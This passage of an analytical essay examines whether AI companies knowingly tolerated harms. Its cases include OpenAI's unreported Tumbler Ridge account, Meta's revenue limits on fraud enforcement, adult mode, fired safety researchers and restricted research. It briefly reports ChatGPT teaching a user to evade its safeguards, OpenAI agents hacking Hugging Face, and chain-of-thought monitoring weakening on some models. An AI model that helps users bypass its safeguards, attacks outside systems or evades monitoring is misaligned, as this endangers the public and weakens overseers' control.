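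Lawsuits filed in September 2026 by people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigations team. One complaint says that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman ratified it.

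Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and that political and public relations factors play no part. The complaint makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but can't yet prove it. No public document supports the claim, and Kwon, as an executive, should know whether it is true.

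But in the statement as Bond quotes it, Kwon doesn't name the person who did decide, and doesn't deny that the investigators recommended a referral. If they did, somebody in Kwon's part of the company or above it presumably turned them down, and that person's reasons matter more than the reporting lines. A manager who sincerely thought the threat wasn't credible made a mistake, perhaps a negligent one, while one who thought it was credible but worried about the headlines consciously disregarded a risk to people's lives. The recommendation and the reply to it would probably show which of these happened.

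### The apology and the revised criteria

On February 26, 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to WTOP (2026), she said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under its "enhanced" rules if it found the account today. She also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact.

OpenAI still tests whether a risk is imminent and credible, but now applies that test more loosely. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the criteria take better account of users who don't mention a target, a weapon or a date. This seems sensible, since a person planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot all of these details. Mental health and behavioral experts also help review hard cases.

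O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had been refining the criteria with experts "over the past several months". The shooting had happened only sixteen days earlier, so some of this work must have come before it. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, and OpenAI didn't answer. If the looser criteria were in force by, say, November 2025, the company could have applied them to the accounts it had recently banned. Rereading every old case would take a lot of work, but rereading the ones in which staff had urged a referral probably wouldn't. If the criteria changed only after the shooting, OpenAI didn't miss that chance, but its improved rule was a response to the deaths and to a government threatening legislation.

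In April Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police. In his letter, quoted by Fortune, he recognized "the harm and irreversible loss your community has suffered". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient" and wanted a national threshold for reporting, which would take the decision away from companies.

An apology and a new rule are weak evidence about what OpenAI knew in 2025, because the company could have acted reasonably on the information it had and still regret the outcome. Its statement that it would refer the same account today is more informative. OpenAI is conceding that the conversations were enough to justify a report, even without anything staff learned later.

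Outsiders can't check this properly. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). An American journalist did reveal some of the conversations in September. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that he learned ChatGPT had taught the suspect how to get around its own safeguards. This is damaging to OpenAI, but a chatbot can fail badly without any employee knowing. OpenAI has asked a US court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's own suit alleges that the promised reforms never came (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

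*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. OpenAI reports that in tests built around difficult cases, safe responses to users who might harm others improved by 16% within long conversations and by 52% across separate ones. It doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many unsafe responses remain. The figures also cover only what ChatGPT tells the user, not whether OpenAI's staff would recognize the same pattern and call the police.

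### What a stricter or looser threshold costs

Suppose a company's software flags 100,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to people planning an attack. These numbers and the results of the two thresholds below are invented.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts reported to the police | 500 | 10,000 |
| Planned attackers reported | 6 | 9 |
| Planned attackers missed | 4 | 1 |
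| Harmless people reported | 494 | 9,991 |
| Harmless people reported for each attacker | 82 | 1,110 |

Even under the strict threshold, almost 99% of the reports concern harmless people, because attackers are rare. Switching to the loose threshold catches three more attackers but also leads to reports on another 9,497 harmless people, about 3,166 for each extra attacker.

A missed attacker may kill several people. A false report usually does much less harm, but the harm isn't trivial. Officers may question a teenager who was writing a horror story, or turn up armed at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. Other users hear about it and stop confiding in the chatbot, including some whom it might have persuaded to get help. If each report takes three hours of police time, the police spend 30,000 hours under the loose threshold instead of 1,500, and officers who have made a thousand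 pointless visits may not take the next report seriously. The table also counts an attacker as caught if the police receive a report, even though they might not be able to stop the attack.

A company could reasonably choose either threshold. If it chooses the strict one, it knows it will probably miss about four attackers, but that isn't deliberate tolerance, just as a batter doesn't intend the foul balls that will hit spectators over a season. The loose threshold wouldn't obviously prevent more harm than it caused.

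The Tumbler Ridge account was different from a typical flagged account, though. Reviewers had already read it, about a dozen employees had discussed it, and some of them wanted to call the police. Accounts that get this far must be much more likely to belong to a real attacker than the average one in the 100,000, and OpenAI could have reported all of them while staying far from the loose threshold. We hear about this case because a shooting followed, but to judge that policy we would need to know how many other cases there were. If staff urged a referral five times a year, refusing is hard to defend, but if they urged it 5,000 times, the company had a real problem deciding which warnings to believe.

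### A small team and a large queue

The table treats the company's ability to rank accounts as fixed. Better review could catch more attackers with fewer false reports, but it requires enough people to do it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up.

Staffing can set the threshold without anyone acknowledging it. Suppose, in the same invented example, that an investigator spends four hours on each account before a referral and works 1,800 hours a year. Reporting 500 accounts would take about one full-time investigator, and 10,000 would take about 22. A team of three would have to apply something close to the strict threshold, whatever its members thought of it. They might honestly describe each decision as a judgment about risk even though the length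 of the queue was the real constraint.

Whether that amounts to tolerance depends on who knew about the queue. OpenAI could have hired 22 more people. If the team told an executive that it was missing credible threats for lack of staff, and the executive refused to hire, that would be a choice by someone with authority. There is no public evidence of such an exchange. But in May 2026 the Journal reported that OpenAI employees were raising alarms about the company's failures to report violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026). After that report, management can't plausibly claim that the problem was confined to one account.

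The law may also have influenced what the investigators looked for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it required them to search for child exploitation material, but chatbot companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence, according to AI Law Wiki. A company with limited staff will naturally do the required work first. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require reports of planned violence. He told NPR that currently only the people who profit from the product check its safety systems.

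### Meta's threshold for fraud

"Credible and imminent" is vague enough that two careful people could disagree about whether a conversation meets it. Some companies use numerical thresholds, which make their reasoning easier to examine. The best example comes from Meta's advertising business, which doesn't involve chatbots but also requires deciding how sure to be before acting.

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal documents from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, in an article reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that the advertiser was committing fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win Meta's auctions for ad space.

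Banning an advertiser that is 95% likely to be a fraud has a 5% chance of harming an honest business and a 95% chance of stopping a scam. If Meta set its threshold at 95% because the expected harms balance there, it was treating one wrongly banned business as 19 times as bad as one scammer left running (95 divided by 5). At a threshold of 80%, the ratio would be 4.

A ratio of 19 seems to me hard to justify by harm alone, because a wrongly banned business can appeal, while a fraud victim often can't get the money back.

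The policy is more reasonable than it looks from the ratio alone, because suspected scammers below the 95% threshold are still penalized with higher prices. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. But Meta also collected more money from each scam ad that ran.

Other limits depended more directly on money. Meta would block a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. Some difference is fair because a large advertiser runs more ads and will attract more mistaken flags, but a difference this large is hard to explain by mistaken flags alone.

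The clearest case comes from a February 2025 document. In the first half of that year, Meta didn't allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, which Reuters calculated as about $135 million out of $90 billion. According to another document, Meta was earning about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud, or $3.5 billion in six months. If the team had kept strictly to the limit, it could have given up less than 4% of that income.

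A certainty threshold protects honest advertisers from mistakes, but a revenue limit protects Meta's income, because it would apply even if the team were completely certain that every ad it blocked was a scam. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails," but pointed out that the limit also covered harmless ads blocked by mistake, so it gave staff some reason to be accurate.

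Stone replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit. That could be true, since a finance team may forecast the cost of enforcement without capping it, but the manager's message reads more like an instruction. Stone also said that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach, that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. He called Meta's internal estimate that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue came from scams and other banned ads "rough and overly-inclusive", but declined to give a corrected figure.

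### Telling a defensible threshold from tolerance

Both companies deliberately chose not to act on some dangers, as any company with a threshold must. Knowing who set a threshold helps in judging whether it was defensible. People responsible for safety can get it wrong, but they have no obvious reason to set it too high. At OpenAI, Kwon says that the investigators and lawyers define the standards, while the plaintiffs allege that public relations staff made the final decision in the case that mattered most. At Meta, the documents describe an anti-fraud team that worked under a limit based on company revenue.

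A company could defend a strict threshold, even after a disaster, if it had estimated how many attackers or scammers each option would miss and how many innocent people it would hurt. OpenAI says it consulted experts on its criteria but has given no such estimate. Meta had many estimates, but some compared the wrong things. A November 2024 document compared the revenue from legally risky scam ads with the likely cost of regulatory settlements, and recorded that the company's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone disputed that this was Meta's policy. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta safety investigator, says in Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune* that regulators shouldn't tolerate in technology what they "wouldn't tolerate" from banks.

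The best test is probably what the company does once it learns what its threshold misses. One miss should make the company check the threshold, but it doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong, since the strict rule in the invented example misses four attackers even when it works as intended. Meta's staff examined 146 scams reported by the Singapore police and found that only 23% broke the company's rules. Most of the others violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Once staff know that a rule misses most of the cases the police send them, keeping it unchanged is a deliberate choice.

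Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers is the most troubling example. According to a second Reuters investigation, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's advertising revenue from China in the second half of 2024. A document from late that year records that the team was then "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg didn't order its disbanding and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Still, Meta knew about the harm and had a method that worked, and someone with authority ended its use. Unless the global effort was a serious replacement, this meets all three tests for deliberate tolerance.

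OpenAI, by contrast, loosened its criteria so that it would now report the account it had not reported. On the public evidence, its June 2025 decision looks more like a bad rule or bad judgment than deliberate tolerance, though proof that an executive overruled the investigators for publicity reasons would change that. O'Leary also promised transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police. The most useful disclosure would be how often the company declined a referral its staff had recommended, and what those users did afterward.

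## When objectors, advisers or research are removed

When a company rejects a proposal, as Meta reportedly did with the off switch for parents, someone has at least considered it. An objection can also go unanswered because the person who raised it has no say in the decision or leaves the company, or because the company stops the research that would have supported it. These cases are harder to interpret than a rejection, because companies also have ordinary reasons to ignore advisers, dismiss employees and cancel studies.

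### The council that opposed adult mode

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts, mostly in psychology, mental health and child development. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council's role was to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. The company wrote that it would "remain responsible for the decisions we make". Individual members had already helped OpenAI choose which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress.

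Hours later, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica. He hadn't told his employees beforehand, and the post caused frustration inside the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

Altman defended the plan, which became known as adult mode. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described his tone as defiant. He called erotica "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults" (Fortune, 2025). The argument is respectable, because erotica is legal for adults and a company needs a reason to forbid it. But Altman also suggested that the plan would increase growth and revenue, according to the Journal.

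OpenAI briefed the council on its progress in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed the plan. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the eight members mainly warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way in. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

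So the council could perhaps influence how adult mode worked, but not whether it existed. That is normal for an advisory body, and OpenAI had never promised anything more. But the advice still mattered, because after January OpenAI's leaders could no longer say that nobody had warned them about dependence or underage users.

They also had a figure showing that OpenAI's age-detection system was at one point misidentifying about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would mean 12 million minors classified as adults. Many of them wouldn't have looked for erotica, and the error rate may have fallen since. OpenAI had also said that it would treat anyone whose age it couldn't confidently confirm as under 18, but this doesn't protect minors whom the system confidently misidentifies as adults.

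A fairly obvious alternative for OpenAI was to make everyone who wanted adult mode prove their age, though this would have reduced users' privacy somewhat and put some of them off. The company did plan one real limit, which was to launch adult mode with text only and no erotic images, voice or video. That would have made some abuses less likely but done little about emotional dependence, which people can develop through text alone.

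OpenAI postponed adult mode early in March 2026, saying it wanted to focus on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely after employees and investors raised concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which cites the Financial Times. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Adult mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

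The council therefore got the result it wanted, and OpenAI's final reason for stopping is close to the council's first warning. But the council probably didn't change anyone's mind by itself. OpenAI heard the warning in January and carried on. By the time it stopped, its investors were uneasy and its engineers were struggling. The Next Web (2026) reports that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.

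No user ever got adult mode, so it can't be a case of deliberate tolerance. If OpenAI had launched it in early 2026 with the 12% error rate and no proof of age, it would have come close to one, because the company would have had a specific warning, a workable alternative and a decision by its chief executive.

### The executive who opposed it

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had also spoken out against the company's plan for adult mode, according to TechSpot. OpenAI fired her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. The company said her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. In *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, Landymore reports that Beiermeister denies discriminating against anyone and that the dismissal followed a leave of absence. He calls the affair "shady".

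The timing looks bad, since she lost her job in the month that the council objected. But adult mode was under discussion at OpenAI from October to March, so a dismissal at any point in those six months would have looked suspicious. The accusation also came from a colleague, although managers decided what to do about it. Outsiders can't judge whether her opposition played a part without knowing when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether OpenAI had treated similar complaints about other executives the same way, and none of this is public.

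Her departure weakened the opposition, whatever the reason. A vice president can object at every meeting about a product, while an outside council hears about it only when the company chooses to brief it. Still, OpenAI shelved adult mode two months after firing her, so if the firing was meant to clear the way for it, it didn't work.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The reason for a dismissal is even more disputed in a case from autumn 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two outside groups examine its internal records of the attack: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, a safety research organization.

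On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but didn't say what the information was.

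A week later the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The table combines the letter with what each researcher wrote on X.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still developing |
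| Mikita Balesni | Tests of model behavior, and an effort to get companies to keep their models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He checked with his managers, removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-leader of the program on safety cases | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

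OpenAI's answer was firm but general. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies on handling information. *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the company's post on X, which said the three had committed a "significant breach of trust". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

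The letter gives OpenAI's side some support. It acknowledges that Wang opened a sensitive email, though it says she did so by accident and told the executive within minutes. It also says that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, Korbak could have believed he was following the rules while a manager sincerely believed he had broken them.

But unclear rules are usually a reason to clarify them and perhaps give a warning, not to have a security guard walk someone out of the building, as Korbak says happened on his last day. He says OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said to METR or when, and put nothing in writing. Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and invited the company to write to the three with its specific concerns. Reasons such as the privacy of other staff or the sensitivity of the information may justify not publishing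 the evidence, but they don't explain why OpenAI wouldn't give it to the people it was accusing, if their account is right.

The researchers also deny a more serious charge, apparently a rumor, that they were the source of a September article in The Information. The article was about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra models that raised concerns about monitoring them. Researchers monitor such a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. Korbak had been investigating why this worked less well on Astra models. The three say they had no motive to leak, because the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

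It isn't clear that OpenAI was trying to suppress an objection. The letter quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, saying publicly that this kind of monitoring is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which were to embed outside auditors, keep its models monitorable and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. Agreeing was easy, since Altman had already promised in September to embed outside auditors, but outsiders can now check whether OpenAI follows through. If OpenAI cuts METR's access after dismissing METR's main contact, the researchers' account will look much more plausible.

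The letter mainly objects to the effect on colleagues who remain. It argues that if conduct that seemed normal in September could get someone fired in October, nobody at OpenAI knows what is allowed. Wang wrote on X that those who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

This effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. Even if the company had excellent grounds for all three dismissals, an employee who doesn't know those grounds may decide not to call METR back, and that decision would leave no public record. The only public evidence for such a chill comes from the three dismissed researchers, who have the strongest grievance. Open disagreement was also common at the company. In their letter, they mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer for pacing AI development. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out exactly how employees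 may work with outside safety groups, which would be a simple way to reduce the fear whether or not the firings were fair.

### Robinson's resignation

Two days after the news of the dismissals, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he left OpenAI. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that came with the company's major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays long passages from TechCrunch, which didn't report any connection between his departure and the dismissals.

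Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He calls this trial and error, and argues that it "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience of making planes or reactors safe.

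OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The claim had some basis, since OpenAI had confirmed five days before the essay that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

In the passages of the essay that TechCrunch quoted, Robinson doesn't describe an executive who received a particular warning and rejected it. Expecting some failures isn't enough to show deliberate tolerance, so the case depends on whether a slower method was workable and how much harm it would have prevented. Robinson clearly thinks a slower method was workable, at least for the most capable systems. The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because engineers know fairly well how a reactor can fail, while OpenAI learned about some of ChatGPT's faults only from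 people using it.

His most useful evidence is his admission that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for changes, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big ones. If this is accurate, most of the bigger proposals never reached anyone who could refuse them. The company's emails would then contain few refusals, as with OpenAI's break reminder, though the staff most likely to object may have had a good idea of what was wrong.

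Robinson also disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, but insisted that the decision to speak was his alone. Hiring the firm is a reason to read the essay as advocacy, but it does not affect whether his description is correct.

### Why a departure doesn't show its cause

People who quit at about the same time may have different reasons. In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew (2026). Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter about "interconnected crises" in the world and his plan to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. Neither resignation is clear evidence that safety staff were being silenced. Hitzig gave a different reason, and although Sharma wrote of pressure to set aside what mattered most, it would be a guess to say that he left because of silencing.

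A long list of critics who no longer work at OpenAI would look alarming, but it would not by itself prove retaliation, because some would have left anyway. If a tenth of OpenAI's staff left each year for ordinary reasons (an invented rate), about 39 of the 394 employees who signed the petition would leave within a year, or roughly three a month, even if the company had no objection to their views. Ordinary turnover doesn't explain the three simultaneous dismissals, which nobody claims were a coincidence. The best evidence about those would be how OpenAI treated employees who mishandled similar information but had never raised a concern. Laws against retaliation, where they apply, may give a dismissed employee a way to obtain that evidence.

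A resignation can still be valuable evidence if the person describes something specific. Former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told The Washington Post in early 2026 that the company had loosened limits on sexual content in its chatbot Grok to attract users, and that staff had warned managers about sexual images of real people and children. This is more informative than a general complaint about culture because it includes a specific safeguard and a specific warning. But most of the former employees were unnamed, and their accounts don't establish what each manager was told. Musk had said that January that he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok.

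Some objectors stay at their companies. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in late 2023 that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexualized pictures. He asked Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards, but Microsoft kept it available. In March 2024, while still working there, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for them. It then blocked some of the prompts that had produced the pictures. The case is now mostly of historical interest, but it includes a dated warning, a proposed alternative and a product that remained available, details that most resignation letters lack.

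At Google, the people who left were reportedly the ones who wanted to release a chatbot. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas helped build one there, then left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. A mother who sued both companies over her son's suicide alleged that Google had declined to release the chatbot because of its dangers, and that the two men left to bring the technology to the public themselves. Google replied that the companies were separate and that it had no role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. But it had rehired both founders in 2024 as part of a licensing deal. The case has since settled.

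If the allegation is true, Google heeded a warning in 2021, but its refusal protected fewer people than it should have because it applied only to Google. The refusal might also show that Character.AI's founders knew of the dangers when they started, although being told that a product is too risky for a company with a reputation to lose is different from being told that it will hurt children.

### Meta's restricted research

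A company can also prevent objections by blocking the research that would support them. The most detailed allegations of this are about Meta's virtual reality headsets rather than chatbots, but they involve children and the same management.

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former Meta researchers, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Sattizahn said Meta's lawyers began restricting research on virtual reality after a whistleblower leaked the company's studies of Instagram in 2021. He described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, through Meta's headsets. According to Sattizahn, Meta then ordered the researchers to delete the recording. Savage, who had studied the headsets' younger users, said Meta knew many children under 13 were using them and avoided research that would confirm it.

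Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they rested on selectively leaked documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It added that privacy laws require companies to delete information they collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The privacy explanation is stronger than it may sound, because researchers can't keep everything a child tells them, and a careful lawyer might well have ordered that recording destroyed. But the law that protects a child's personal data doesn't require a company to erase every record that adults were propositioning children in its product. Meta could have kept an anonymous note and passed it to someone able to act, and whether anyone did so matters more than the deletion.

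The 180 studies show that Meta didn't end its safety research, but not whether researchers could ask the questions most likely to produce bad answers. A study of how teenagers use parental controls and a study of how many eight-year-olds receive sexual messages each count as one study.

An email from Mark Zuckerberg, made public in the New Mexico lawsuit, is relevant to the motive for removing research. In September 2021, just after The Wall Street Journal had published Meta's own findings about Instagram and teenage girls, he told senior colleagues he was considering changing the company's approach to research on social issues. He added that Apple didn't seem to study such things and attracted less criticism.

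Zuckerberg's observation was probably accurate, and it wasn't an order. A chief executive who has just seen newspapers quote his researchers against him may reasonably wonder whether the research is worth the trouble. The email would be much stronger evidence if Meta's documents connected it to particular studies that managers then cancelled. Without that connection, it shows only that Zuckerberg understood that knowing less could benefit the company.

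The evidence about Meta's lawyers is somewhat stronger. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia Superior Court considered messages in which the lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings about harm to teenagers. A company can normally keep its lawyers' advice secret, but not if it sought the advice to further a crime or fraud. Williams applied this exception because the evidence suggested that the advice was meant to reduce Meta's legal liability by hiding what it knew. Meta strongly disagreed, describing the conversations as routine and saying that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

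The ruling was about which documents the District's lawyers could see, so it doesn't establish that Meta committed fraud. Lawyers can legitimately tell researchers not to exaggerate, and "this proves we are harming teenagers" is often a bad summary of a small survey. But a carefully worded finding is still in the report. The exact messages should show whether Meta's lawyers advised researchers to word findings carefully or to remove them.

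Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that, according to newly unredacted filings, Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. It also aimed, according to the filings, to get academics to "disavow" and "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health. Other researchers dispute Haidt's conclusions, and Meta is entitled to do the same, but it would be in a better position to do so if it had let its staff run the studies they proposed.

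### Why a company may prefer not to know

Zuckerberg's comparison with Apple describes a real problem, because a company that studies the harm its product does creates more evidence against itself to hand over in a lawsuit than one that doesn't. The Raine family's lawyers, for example, used OpenAI's published test scores to argue that the company had tested GPT-4o poorly.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new chatbot feature harms teenagers. A study to find out costs $1 million, and fixing the feature would cost $20 million. If the company doesn't run the study and the feature is harmful, the victims sue without internal evidence. They win 20% of the time, and when they do, the company pays $50 million.

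| | Expected cost to the company | Expected harm to teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Run the study and fix any harm | $1 million + 30% × $20 million = $7 million | Close to none |
| Don't run the study | 30% × 20% × $50 million = $3 million | 30% × $100 million = $30 million |

The last column assumes that an unfixed feature would do harm worth $100 million. The study would save far more than it costs, but the company does better without it because most of the benefit goes to other people. In this example, victims would have to win about 47% of their cases before the study became the cheaper choice for the company. The calculation leaves out the company's worst outcome, in which it runs the study, finds the harm, doesn't fix it and later has to show the report to a jury.

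Companies still have reasons to investigate. A dangerous product can lose customers, regulators may demand tests, and many safety staff care about the answer. Meta tested an unreleased chatbot in 2025 and says it held the product back because of the results. OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and published the figure, although critics were certain to use it against the company.

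The law can treat a strong suspicion as knowledge, which removes part of the advantage of staying ignorant. But it is much harder to prove that an executive strongly suspected something when nobody wrote a report.

Comparisons between companies depend partly on how many people each one employed to look for problems. Most of the documents about chatbots come from Meta and OpenAI, partly because both employed people to test products, study users and argue about the results. A company with a tiny safety team would produce few warnings for a journalist or a court to find, so its record might look cleaner even if its products were no safer.

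The lack of a study isn't proof of guilt either, because it's possible that nobody had thought of the danger or that it didn't exist. The cases worth pursuing are those in which someone proposed a study and a manager refused it, since the refusal is a decision that can leave a record. An email turning down a $1 million study and explaining why could reveal more about a company's intentions than the study would have.

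## How insiders disclose what they know, and what protects them

An email in which a manager refuses a study stays inside the company until somebody discloses it. Unless there is a lawsuit, that person is usually an employee or contractor who tells a superior, a government body or a journalist. American law protects people much better when they go to a superior or the government than when they go to the press, and it doesn't cover some workers and some dangers at all.

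Suppose a contractor in California rates chatbot answers for a large AI company, and under her guidelines she must accept a romantic reply to a user who says he is 14. Meta's standards contained a similar rule until August 2025. She wants to get the rule changed without losing her job.

### Reporting inside the company

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, collected cases and found that most insiders raised their concerns internally first and usually went outside the company only after that failed. An internal report may be the quickest way to fix a bad rule. It also leaves a dated record that the company knew about the problem, which matters if the company later calls the rule an oversight.

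The evidence suggests that a large number of internal complaints is a good sign, though a manager might take it as a bad one. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who compared how actively more than 900 public companies used their internal reporting systems with the companies' later legal troubles. An increase in use of one standard deviation (roughly the gap between a typical company and a fairly heavy user) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. Heavier use wasn't associated with more reports to regulators.

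The link between more complaints and fewer lawsuits is only a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage complaints and get sued less. Companies that used their complaint systems more were also more profitable, and those with weak governance tended to use them less. Still, if complaints mostly reflected misconduct, the companies with more complaints should have faced more lawsuits. A company with few complaints on file may therefore have staff who are afraid to make them.

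There are hints of this at AI companies. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The campaigners chose these remarks, so we can't tell how typical they are.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% includes anyone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim. That makes it a poor estimate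 of how many have kept quiet about a danger to users.

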